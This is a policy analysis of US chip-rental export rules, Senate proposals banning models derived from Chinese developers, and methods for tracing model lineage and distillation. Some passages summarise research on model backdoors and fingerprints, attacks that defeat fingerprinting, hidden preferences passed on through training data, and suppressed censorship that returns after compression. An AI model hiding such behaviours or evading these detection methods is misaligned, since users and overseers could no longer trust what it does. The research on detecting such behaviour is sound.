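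The rule that restricts renting chips to Moonshot also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091, the unenforced entry for closed weights. That entry was the only export control BIS had written specifically for model weights.

### Two ways to run K3 in Singapore

Suppose a Singapore provider with no Chinese owner has 400 B300s, enough for about twice the threshold. It downloads K3 and sells answers to banks and shops in Singapore under its own name. It doesn't need a licence for computing provided to a Chinese company, because it is using the chips for itself and its customers. It would need a licence to import more chips, because it is in Singapore. K3's origin doesn't affect either result, and both would be the same if the provider ran only Google's Gemma.

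Under the K3 licence, a large enough provider must have an agreement with Moonshot and may have to share its revenue. The provider probably still wouldn't be computing "for" Moonshot, because Moonshot would receive money but no control over the chips. That might change if the agreement reserved a fixed number of chips for K3 or let Moonshot decide which customers got priority.

Now suppose the same provider uses the same 400 chips to run K3 on Moonshot's behalf. Moonshot signs up the customers, sets the prices and pays the provider for the machines. Even if every customer is a Singapore bank and no Moonshot employee logs in to a server, the provider is supplying computing power for Moonshot's own business. The words "to or for" seem to cover that, so the provider would need a licence.

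Moonshot could try to turn the second arrangement into the first by ending its contract for the machines, letting the provider sell K3 under the provider's name and taking a share of the revenue. The chips, the model and the banks would stay the same, and Moonshot might earn nearly as much. BIS could object that Moonshot still had indirect access if, for example, Moonshot kept control of the customer accounts. It is unclear where BIS would draw that line.

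Publishing weights makes this arrangement much easier, because Moonshot doesn't have to trust each provider to keep them secret. The rule may therefore encourage Chinese developers to publish their weights, since they can then reach foreign customers through other companies' chips.

A third arrangement is harder to classify. A Chinese-owned shopping company in Singapore could buy answers from the provider instead of renting its machines. If the company used enough answers to keep 300 B300s busy, BIS might say the company had indirect access to significant computing power. The provider could reply that it had sold a finished service, as it did to the banks. That reply seems weaker if the company reserves particular chips than if it pays by the token and shares chips with other customers.

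### Training, inference and recommender systems

The rule opens by saying its purpose is to stop Chinese companies from using American chips "to train advanced SI models", but later refers to computing power for "training or running" them. The same threshold applies to both, and BIS cites military uses, cyberattacks and disinformation as reasons to worry about either. A rented cluster above the threshold therefore needs a licence even if Moonshot uses it only to answer customers' everyday questions.

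Limiting chip rentals regardless of use is sensible in one respect, because providers can count the chips a customer rents but usually can't see what the customer runs on them. A limit that applied only to training would require providers to inspect customers' work, and a developer could switch a cluster from inference to training overnight.

The exclusion for commercial recommender systems creates that problem. These systems choose which products or videos to show people, and BIS considers that they do not pose the same threat. Garekar expects the exclusion to help online retailers such as Sea Limited and TikTok's local operations. But it applies to a type of system rather than a type of company. If TikTok's parent, ByteDance, rents 1,000 B300s for recommendations and uses half of them at night to train a chatbot, the provider will not be able to tell from the rental bill.

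### Customer checks at home and abroad

The rule covers exports and transfers in foreign countries, so it does not apply to chips in an American data centre. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a separate rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without issuing a final version, and President Trump revoked the executive order on which the reporting duty was based on his first day back in office.

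Customer checks have since become a condition of exporting chips. Under a January 2026 rule on licences for certain advanced chips, published in the Federal Register, the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. The applicant must also list any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The November rule goes further by requiring data centres to trace their customers' owners. A cloud provider in Malaysia may now have to know more about who rents its chips than one in Virginia does.

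### Early effects on Chinese developers

The first reported effects are on new business. Moonshot reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal in Indonesia, one of the five countries where shipments of chips now need a licence. At $5 an hour per chip, $150 million would be enough to rent about 1,100 B300s for three years, more than five times the threshold. A provider that had to buy the chips first would have needed one licence to ship them there and another to rent them to Moonshot.

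There were also reports of delays to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 and to the next Kimi model. In December, SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, published a count of delayed or cancelled cloud business. A cancelled contract is fairly good evidence that providers took the rule seriously. A late model is weaker evidence, because the rule had been in force for only 16 days by 5 December, and data centres that already served Zhipu or Moonshot still had more than two months to get a licence. Developers also miss release dates for many other reasons, and those running late have an interest in blaming the US government.

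If the rule is causing the delays, users of open models would probably fall further behind users of the best closed models within months. A bank that already runs K3.1 Pro would notice the rule only when it looked for an upgrade.

### Evasion, Chinese chips and the cost to Singapore

One objection is that Chinese companies will evade the limits. A laboratory in Beijing can have a firm with no Chinese shareholders rent the chips, or rent just under the threshold from each of five unrelated providers. The rule addresses the first tactic better than a simple ownership test would, because it also covers indirect access. Singaporean ownership no longer makes a firm a safe customer if its only client is a Chinese laboratory. Renting from five providers is harder to stop, since no provider can see what the others have rented out, but the laboratory could hardly use the five clusters for a single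 training run without linking them.

The American government can also press other countries to help. It can restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, tighten chip licences for them, or put the companies involved on the Entity List. Five days after the rule took effect, BIS listed Alibaba's Apex and six companies tied to Megaspeed. A data centre that depends on regular deliveries from Nvidia has good reason to avoid being listed.

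A second objection is that Chinese developers will switch to Chinese chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that China is already building its own AI chip industry, and losing access to rented American chips gives Chinese developers more reason to buy from it. The switch could also affect users of their published models. If Zhipu designs its next model to run best on Huawei's chips, a company in Brazil that downloads the weights may want Huawei's chips too.

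Supporters of the rule can answer that Moonshot would hardly have considered spending $150 million in Indonesia if it could get enough good chips in China. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have foreign factories make the advanced chips they design, because it removes some of the ways a factory could show that such chips were not meant for data centres. Chinese chips will therefore probably be slow to replace foreign ones, though the rule gives Chinese chipmakers more customers in the meantime. How long this takes depends mostly on how many advanced chips China's factories can make.

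The harm to other countries is the most immediate of the three. Garekar writes that the rule could "snuff out" South-east Asia's data centre boom. Within hours of the announcement, two Singapore ministries said they were talking to affected companies and American officials, and were looking for ways to "facilitate trusted access" for Singapore companies. They added that Singapore did not condone companies using the country to get round other countries' export controls. If BIS quickly grants licences to local companies with no Chinese customers, most of the harm to them may be delay and paperwork. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, but Johnson reports that it put the rule into force without asking for any first.

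Even if licences were granted quickly, local companies would be worse off than their American competitors. A Singapore start-up that wants to sell K3 to local banks must get a licence for its chips, while Amazon can bring in chips for the same purpose without one. Some of the start-up's customers will probably move to Amazon, and more of Asia's use of Chinese open models would then depend on companies that the American government can regulate directly.

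## How far do bans follow a model into products built on it?

An American company can download a Chinese model, retrain it and sell the result under its own brand. The Pentagon already bans DeepSeek's models, but it is doubtful whether the ban covers products that American companies build from them. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would extend the ban to models derived from a listed company's models. Trump administration officials have also discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Both measures would mostly affect American businesses, many of which have never dealt with a Chinese developer.

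### The Senate bill

The existing ban is section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), it stops the Defense Department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, from High Flyer (the hedge fund behind DeepSeek) or from "covered nations" (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea). WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) adds that the ban also covers contractors' use of such systems, although the defence secretary can grant case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research or counterterrorism.

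The Senate Armed Services Committee reported the next year's bill on 15 June 2026. According to the text in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), section 1651 would add ten companies to the ban by name: Baidu, Zhipu, Moonshot, 01.AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and Xiaomi. It would also require the defence secretary to issue guidance that he is only asked to consider under current law. A committee's text often changes before the two chambers agree on a final bill, so this wording may not become law.

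The most important addition is a ban on any "derivative model" of a listed company's AI. The bill defines this as a model whose weights, parameters or training outputs are "derived in whole or in material part" from another model. The definition covers models made by fine-tuning, quantization (storing each weight in fewer bits), distillation, merging or "any other adaptation technique".

Section 1651 also widens the definition of a "covered artificial intelligence company". Any AI company based in China would count, including StepFun, which the September advisory accused of distillation but the bill does not name. An AI company on the government's trade blacklists would also count, wherever it is based. Under this definition, an Entity List designation could affect what the Pentagon may use, although the designation does not by itself stop anyone from using a firm's models.

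The definition also includes any company that "produces or provides" derivatives of a covered company's models. Nvidia seems to qualify, because it has published compressed versions of DeepSeek-R1. Whether the Pentagon would then have to avoid all of Nvidia's models or only those derivatives probably depends on the guidance.

Other proposals also work through government purchasing. The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), a House bill, concerns federal procurement more widely. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in 2025, would have the government keep a public list of foreign adversaries' models, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025). A purchasing officer can check a list more easily than trace what a model was built from, but a company can quickly rename a model. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley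 proposed a much broader ban on importing Chinese AI technology. His bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senator Hawley Introduces Sweeping U.S.-China AI Decoupling Bill* (2025).

### Four steps away from Qwen

Suppose the Ohio company wants to sell software to the Pentagon and starts with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. It changes the model in four steps.

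| Step | What happens to Qwen's weights | Is the result a derivative model? |
|---|---|---|
| Compress from 16 bits to 4 | All remain, in rounded form; the file shrinks from 64 GB to 16 GB | Yes |
| Fine-tune on the company's own documents | All remain, slightly changed | Yes |
| Merge with a second model | Some or all remain, mixed with the other model's | Yes, if Qwen's part is "material" |
| Train a small American model on the merged model's answers | None remain | Arguable |

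The first two steps are easy to classify, because the bill names both techniques and every weight in the file started as one of Qwen's. The third depends on the second model. The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights, so that 0.020 and 0.030 become 0.025. This usually works only if both models have the same design and a common ancestor, since otherwise the corresponding weights serve different functions. The second model is therefore likely to be another version of Qwen, in which case the merged model descends entirely from Alibaba's. The company could instead stack layers from Qwen on layers from an American model and retrain the result. If Qwen supplied 16 of 64 layers, somebody would have to decide whether a quarter is material, because the bill gives no percentage.

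At the fourth step, the company would have two decent arguments for the first time. The first is that the bill bans derivatives of the listed companies' AI but does not separately mention derivatives of derivatives, and the small model learned from the merged model, not from Qwen. The government could reply that nothing in the definition requires direct descent. That reply is strong for the second and third steps, where the model file still contains Qwen's own weights, but weaker for the fourth.

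The other argument is about quantity. Suppose the American model was already trained on two trillion tokens of text, and the company adds 500,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. Those answers make up only one part in 4,000 of its training data, but they could account for most of its skill at the task the Pentagon is paying for. The bill doesn't specify whether to count the answers' share of the data or their effect on the model's skill.

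So none of these steps puts the company clearly outside the definition. The Senate's test also counts distilled models as derivatives. If Kratsios is right that Moonshot distilled Fable to make K3, then K3 is a derivative of an American model under that test, though nobody would call it American for that reason.

The definition covers only models, however. If a supplier's programmers use GLM to write ordinary software, that software is not a derivative model, even if it contains the kind of security flaw that CrowdStrike found in code generated by DeepSeek-R1.

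### Composer 2 and R1 1776

In March 2026 Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, released Composer 2 without saying which model it was built on. Within days a user noticed an identifier for Kimi K2.5 in the service's traffic, and the company confirmed that it had used that model as the base. Lee Robinson, an Anysphere executive, said about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base and the rest into Anysphere's own training.

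Composer 2 would still be a derivative under section 1651, because Anysphere fine-tuned Kimi's weights. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, however, a company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. By Robinson's figures, Anysphere used about three times as much compute as the original training. European regulators would probably treat Anysphere as responsible for its own model, while the Pentagon would treat Composer 2 as Moonshot's.

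SpaceX has since bought Anysphere, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. If Anysphere were still selling Composer 2 when section 1651 took effect, SpaceX, one of the Pentagon's main launch contractors, would own a covered company.

R1 1776 is a harder case for supporters of the ban. Perplexity, an American AI search company, published the model in February 2025 as a version of DeepSeek-R1 without the Chinese government's censorship. Its experts identified about 300 censored topics, and the company fine-tuned R1 on about 40,000 prompts about them. It openly named R1 as the parent model. Under current law, Perplexity could argue that it, not DeepSeek, developed R1 1776. Section 1651 would remove that argument, even though Perplexity had changed the model to fix a fault the ban's supporters complain about.

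The repair was also less thorough than it looked. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a 70-billion-parameter version of Perplexity's model. It answered freely on censored topics at full precision, but after compression it again gave refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Fine-tuning had evidently suppressed the behaviour without removing it. A buyer who tested only the full model and then ran the compressed one to save money could miss these refusals.

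### Proving descent

The Pentagon would rely first on disclosures from contractors. Section 1652 of the same bill would require them to submit a "functional bill of materials" before they win, renew or extend a contract for anything that uses AI. The document would list each model's supplier, origin, lineage and licence, and each training dataset's origin and country. Contractors would have to provide an updated version within 48 hours of a request. A contractor that lied could face triple damages under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government.

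Other records can help check a contractor's account. Hugging Face lets publishers name a model's parent on its page, and the copyright notice that the MIT licence requires can also identify the original developer. But someone has to fill in these records, and a contractor can unknowingly repeat a supplier's mistake. An identifier that the company had failed to remove was the decisive evidence in Cursor's case.

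Investigators who can get both sets of weights can compare them for signs of a shared origin. Two models that start training from different random numbers end up with unrelated weights, even if they learn from the same text. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used this fact to test 210 pairs drawn from 21 open-weight models, and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. Their tests still worked when one model had been heavily fine-tuned. A second version, designed for cases where a company tries to hide the connection, also worked after the researchers rearranged a model or retrained single layers from scratch. The researchers also used it to identify which parts of a larger Llama model Meta had cut down to make a smaller one. These results cover a small set of models, but they suggest that investigators could settle the first three steps of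 the Ohio example fairly reliably.

Some of these comparisons are less careful. In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed an "extraordinary correlation" between the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and those of a Qwen model. Huawei denied building on another company's model, and critics questioned whether the group's measure could distinguish copies from independent models. A procurement office that relied on such a measure could deny a contract to a company that had built its model independently.

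Most commercial models are available only through an API, so investigators could examine only their answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave a suspected descendant and its supposed parent the same prompts, and checked whether they agreed more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, the test was right 90–95% of the time when it identified a model as a descendant, and it found 80–90% of the real descendants. The largest of these models had four billion parameters, less than a seven-hundredth of K3's total.

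Even at those rates, many of the products flagged by the test could be innocent if few products descended from banned models. Suppose the Pentagon tested 1,000 products, of which 100 had banned ancestors. At the middle of the reported ranges, the test would catch 85 of them, miss 15 and wrongly flag about seven others. If only ten products had banned ancestors, about half of those flagged would be innocent at the same error rates. Such a test is accurate enough to help decide which companies to ask for their weights, but not to justify cancelling a contract.

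Unusual training data can also reveal a model's origin. In 2024 a group that included two Stanford students released a model called Llama3-V. Developers linked to Tsinghua University in Beijing showed that it could read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips, and that it made the same mistakes as their own model. The developers had scanned and labelled the strips themselves and had not published the data. The students apologised and withdrew the model.

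A developer can plant this kind of evidence deliberately by training a model to give a secret answer to a secret prompt, which is technically a harmless backdoor called a fingerprint. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery and colleagues (2025) put 24,576 fingerprints into an eight-billion-parameter Llama model without making it noticeably worse. But in a later paper, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and other researchers defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. The Pentagon would also need to get the secret prompts from the developer. Moonshot might plant fingerprints to catch hosts that avoid its licence fees, but it would hardly share the prompts to help enforce a ban on its own models.

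Distillation is the hardest kind of descent to prove. A student model built on an American base has American weights, so comparing weights can't identify the teacher. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa et al., 2025) tried to identify teachers from their students' writing. Shared words and phrases were unreliable evidence, grammatical patterns worked better, and the method needed a short list of candidate teachers. A chatbot calling itself DeepSeek is also weak evidence, since it could have learned that from the web. For the fourth step, the government would mostly depend on the company's records or a former employee.

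### Making users disclose

The disclosure plan would apply to companies that use Chinese models, whether or not they build anything on them. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models", and that the few Chinese ones it uses are open-source and run only through approved American providers. A notice on its website that it uses Qwen would be accurate, but many customers would probably assume their messages went to China unless Airbnb also explained that American providers run the model.

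Three people described the plan to Reuters, but no text is public, so it is unclear whether the plan would cover derivatives. If it did not, a company could avoid the notice by fine-tuning and renaming Qwen. If it did, Cursor would have had to disclose Kimi, and a bank whose programmers use Cursor might have had to disclose it too. The White House science office, one of the two bodies discussing the plan, advises the president and does not regulate businesses, so a binding duty would need an agency with the right powers or an act of Congress.

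The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China have written to Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash asking for information. DoorDash's co-founder has said the company sends some internal tasks to Kimi. One of the chairs, John Moolenaar, welcomed the disclosure idea and noted that risks remain even when American companies run the models themselves, which is true of backdoors and insecure code. According to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), a bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and require the government, rather than companies, to publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

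Mistakes are easier to undo under a disclosure rule than under a ban. A company that wrongly names Qwen can correct its website, but a contractor that wrongly loses a contract may not get it back. However, disclosure may do little to shame companies out of using Chinese models. The three most used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese, and Reuters reported in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

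### Whether a ban should cover derivatives

The argument for covering derivatives is that a ban on the original model alone does almost nothing. If the Pentagon bans Qwen but not a compressed Qwen with a new name, someone can make the compressed version in a few hours, and an outsider may never notice. Dangers that come from training can also survive renaming and attempted repair, as the censorship in R1 1776 did.

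The argument against extending a ban to products built on a model is that a rule aimed at twelve Chinese companies would also restrict American ones. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that American companies had lost the lead in open models to Chinese ones. He said even major American firms use Chinese models because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet. For a company that wants to build a specialised model without paying for the initial training, the best starting point is often a Chinese model. Under section 1651 the company could still use one, but it would lose the Pentagon as a customer, and possibly defence contractors too.

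Restrictions on Chinese models could also cover some American ones. Reuters names Nvidia's Nemotron among the American open-weight models, but in 2025 Nvidia trained several Nemotron models partly on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, which is distillation under the Senate's definition. If that part is "material", the Pentagon would have to give up some of the models it might otherwise buy in place of Chinese ones. The rule would also put Nvidia at a disadvantage for documenting this training, since a competitor that used the same data without disclosing it would probably keep its contract.

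Much of this difficulty comes from the word "distillation" in the definition. A ban that covered only models containing a listed company's weights would still catch renaming, compression, fine-tuning and most merging. Investigators could check for those weights by comparing files, and a contractor could clear itself by letting them do so. Such a ban would also cover the models most likely to inherit hidden faults. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found that models trained on strings of numbers written by a model with a preference for owls acquired the same preference, even though the numbers had nothing to do with owls. This happened only when both models shared a base model.

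A narrower ban would miss some faults. The Llama model in CrowdStrike's test was trained on R1's answers but didn't share a base with R1, and it still produced insecure code, presumably because those answers contained the same flaws. A determined company could also use distillation to get round the ban, though it would have to pay for the extra training and would often end up with a weaker model. The Pentagon could deal with those cases by testing the finished product for insecure code and political slant, and it would be wise to test purely American models too.

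## Should a rule attach to the firm, its conduct or the model's capability?

People in the American debate of July and August 2026 disagreed about what should count against a Chinese model. Hardly anyone defended covert distillation or openly asked for a ban on all open-weight models. A rule could depend on the developer's ties to the Chinese state, on whether the developer broke rules to build the model, or on what the model can do in tests. Moonshot's K3 is a good case for comparing these approaches because officials accused the company of specific misconduct and more evidence came out in September.

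### What the parties asked for

The White House's Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable and using restricted Nvidia chips. Both charges concerned the company's conduct rather than its publication of weights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "Open source is not open season on American IP," as quoted in Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. But the penalties he threatened, sanctions and Entity List designations, would apply to the whole company.

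The industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories when it appeared on 24 July (Fortune, 2026) and more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft. The signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights, but they ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They defend distillation as a normal technique and want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful copying. Many of them earn money when people run open models, whoever made them. The letter never mentions China, so a company could sign it and still support sanctions on Moonshot.

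Nearly 200 start-ups had sent President Trump a separate letter earlier that week, asking him not to cut off the open models they build on, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. *Regulate, Don't Ban* seems to confuse the two letters. It quotes the industry as accepting "proportionate safeguards" and treats this as an opening for mandatory tests, but the phrase does not appear in the letter of 24 July. That letter's signatories praise "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" but do not ask for it to be mandatory.

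Dario Amodei ranks the dangers differently in a 27 July post published by Anthropic. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for war or repression. He calls it "irrelevant" whether that government publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. He therefore asks first for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then for action against large-scale distillation, and finally for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which K3 undercuts on price, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* adds that the company is preparing to go public.

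David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote on X that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", according to Axios. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he warned against "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture".

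The two Just Security articles favour testing but would use the results differently. *Regulate, Don't Ban* would admit any model that passes, including a Chinese one. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, would use the results to justify restricting Chinese models and would also punish their developers.

| Position | Ties to the Chinese state | Distillation and smuggling | Capability |
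|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Not the stated ground | Sanctions or Entity List | Voluntary review of closed models |
| Industry letter | Not mentioned | Targeted action against unlawful copying | Evaluation, with no mandate |
| Amodei | No chips for China, but no ban on using its models | Unspecified measures to deter it | Mandatory tests, open and closed |
| Sacks | No ban | Accepts that it happens | Opposes "bureaucratic controls" |
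| *Regulate, Don't Ban* | Not a ground | Trade commission case | Tests as a condition of sale |
| *Test, Standardize, Restrict* | Possible ground for naming developers | Sanctions | Standards first, then supply-chain restrictions |

Sacks is right that closed developers would gain from more scrutiny of open ones, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) makes the same point. But Amodei has publicly opposed the ban that would help Anthropic most, and a measure can be sensible even if its sponsor profits from it. Sacks also doesn't dispute that distillation happens. Another article in Just Security recalls that when DeepSeek released R1, he said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. His objection is strongest against rules that no open developer could meet, and badly designed tests could produce such rules.

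### State control as a reason

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests that the Commerce Department could use its ICTS powers against named developers such as Moonshot because of their ties to Chinese security services. The department would not have to prove theft or show that the model does harm today. This argument has some merit, because a developer that must obey a hostile intelligence service could hide a backdoor that no tester would find.

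Deciding which companies qualify is difficult. Chinese law requires every company in the country to cooperate with intelligence work. If that obligation is enough, the rule covers all Chinese developers and there is little reason to single out Moonshot. If the department wants evidence of closer ties, it has to find that evidence for each company.

There is little public evidence of such ties for Moonshot. In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and the FBI said the distillation campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this was an inference and that the agencies gave no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns. In the same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a Kimi user, probably affiliated with the Chinese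 military, who asked the model to analyse surveillance data about one person. That would make the military a customer of Moonshot. It would be odd to treat this as proof of control, especially as Moonshot had secretly passed the request on to Claude.

A rule about state control also gives a developer no reason to behave better, because the developer cannot change which government controls it. Zhipu had been on the Entity List for 17 months for supporting China's military modernisation when it began the campaign against Claude that Anthropic detected in June 2026. Anthropic attributed to Zhipu more than 3.4 million exchanges over 17 days in June and July. Because Zhipu was already listed, the government could not deter it by threatening to list it. Sanctions were still available, but the administration had not used them.

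### Did Moonshot distil Fable?

Kratsios wrote on 22 July that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models, which let it switch between ways of accessing them to avoid detection. He also said it had used Nvidia GB300 servers, either newly acquired or through Thailand. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* notes that he did not explain how the government knew that K3 came from Fable.

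Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other companies' models and credited its own innovations, according to *Regulate, Don't Ban*. Fable came out 37 days before K3, and the blogger ignacyr reports that Moonshot called this too little time to train such a model. The usable time was even shorter, because the June export order required Anthropic to switch Fable off for about 19 of those days. China's commerce ministry also cited the short interval between releases in a statement translated by CSET.

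In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert concludes from the timing that Fable "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher" for K3. Distilled answers help most in supervised fine-tuning, when a developer trains its model to reproduce good answers to roughly a million prompts. A long period of reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Fable's answers would have had to arrive before most of that work. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that Chinese laboratories could not afford to use Fable throughout reinforcement learning. His newsletter signed the July letter, but his argument depends on how training works, so others can check it.

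Moonshot could have collected the answers quickly. Anthropic later attributed more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Moonshot, or about 250,000 a day. At that rate, a million answers would have taken four days. If each was 10,000 tokens long, they would have cost about $500,000 at Fable's list price of $50 per million output tokens, which a company of Moonshot's size could afford. It would have been harder to fit the later training into the two weeks between Fable's return on 1 July and K3's launch. Moonshot could have added a late round of fine-tuning to a nearly finished model, but this would probably explain only a small part of K3's ability.

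The September evidence is stronger for the broader accusation, that Moonshot extracted data from Anthropic's models, than for the original one, that it used Fable to train K3. According to SecureWorld, the advisory repeats the Fable claim and describes the extraction as part of a campaign that began by mid-2025. Anthropic attributes the 23 million exchanges to Moonshot with "high confidence" but describes them as a campaign against its Opus models. It says that only one of the distillation cases in its report involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and it describes such an attempt in Zhipu's case. Anthropic's account therefore doesn't confirm Kratsios's claim. The government may have other intelligence, or Anthropic may have left something out.

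Anthropic's allegations against Moonshot are serious even leaving Fable aside. Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, presented the answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges to train its models. In February, before Fable existed, Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million exchanges to the company. These allegations rest on Anthropic's own records, but they are much more specific than Kratsios's post and hard to reconcile with Moonshot's blanket denial.

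Moonshot probably did distil Claude covertly, but Fable probably contributed little to K3. A conduct rule doesn't need to depend on which Claude model Moonshot copied, because using false accounts is just as fraudulent with Opus as with Fable. Officials built their public case on the claim about Fable, the least plausible part of the accusation, which gave Moonshot an easy way to dispute the rest.

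China's commerce ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that American companies distil Chinese models. Some do, but DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows it, while Anthropic's terms forbid it. Anthropic's critics make a better comparison when, as Axios reports, they call the company an awkward messenger because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. The settlement weakens Anthropic's claim to moral superiority, but Moonshot's accounts were still fake.

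### What a penalty would require the government to prove

To list a company, the Entity List committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. Anthropic's records would probably meet that standard, but Kratsios's post, which cites no evidence, would not meet it by itself. The Treasury's standard is also low. Judges mostly ask whether the Treasury's file gives a reasonable basis for the decision, and the file can include classified material that the company never sees.

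Courts sometimes refuse to defer to the government. In March 2021 a federal judge suspended investment restrictions on Xiaomi, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. The Pentagon had relied mainly on a state award to Xiaomi's founder and on the company's investments in 5G and AI. It dropped the label two months after the ruling. A court might also block a sanction on Moonshot that relied only on Fable's release date and a resemblance between Fable's answers and those of Moonshot's model.

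*Regulate, Don't Ban* calls it "a clear abuse" to use national security powers to protect one company's intellectual property. That seems too strong, because distillation can also weaken chip controls. Amodei argues that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. But the low standard of proof is a good reason for the government to publish what evidence it can.

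The article proposes that Anthropic take its claim to the International Trade Commission, which can bar imports that infringe patents, copyrights or trade secrets. Anthropic would have to show that its claim was more likely true than not, after both sides had exchanged evidence. In a trade secret case, it would have to identify the secret, prove that Moonshot took it improperly and show harm to an American industry. Claude's full reasoning is a better candidate for a trade secret than the answers Anthropic sells, because Anthropic withholds the reasoning. The September report says that Moonshot extracted it too. If Moonshot ignored the case, the commission could presume that Anthropic's factual allegations were true.

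Even a win at the commission might not affect K3. The commission's power covers imported "articles", and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that these must be physical things. The case concerned digital models of teeth sent from Pakistan to Texas over the internet. Under that ruling, the commission could block a disk containing K3 at the port but not a download of it. Anthropic could instead sue Moonshot in an ordinary court for breach of contract or computer fraud. It would struggle to collect damages in Beijing, though it might try to claim the money that Amazon now owes Moonshot for K3.

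The chip accusation should be easier to document, since servers have serial numbers and shipping records. But if Moonshot rented lawfully exported servers in Thailand before K3's release, it may have broken no rule, because BIS did not restrict large-scale chip rentals to Chinese companies until November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House's account (Stan, 2026, *White House*). A conduct rule has to distinguish smuggling from using a gap in the law, such as the one BIS narrowed in November.

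### Stopping distillation without a penalty

Developers can also make distillation harder without waiting for a government. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman called it "definitely a technical issue", according to Axios. There was some evidence in late November that better defences work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Zhipu's plans who said increasingly effective safeguards had helped delay GLM-5.5. If so, Zhipu still depends on distillation to some extent, which counts against Lambert's view that it is becoming less important. However, the claim comes from one anonymous source. Zhipu also released GLM-5.4 that week, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design made it perform like models three or four times as large.

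Distillers deterred by one company's defences can move to another company. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to another American developer's leading model, whose safeguards Zhipu considered weaker. This gives companies a reason to share information about suspicious accounts, as the September advisory recommends.

The advisory also recommends secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* warns that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse service and have no way of knowing. The AI company needs no proof to do this, and the customer can't appeal. Closing an account is harsher, but the customer finds out and can complain.

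### Who would test a foreign open model?

*Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes allowing a model into the American market only after it passes tests for cyberattack skills, biological weapons risks and escape from human control. The article acknowledges that China might not want an American agency to test its models, but responds that China already requires every developer, foreign or domestic, to pass content checks before offering a model to the Chinese public.

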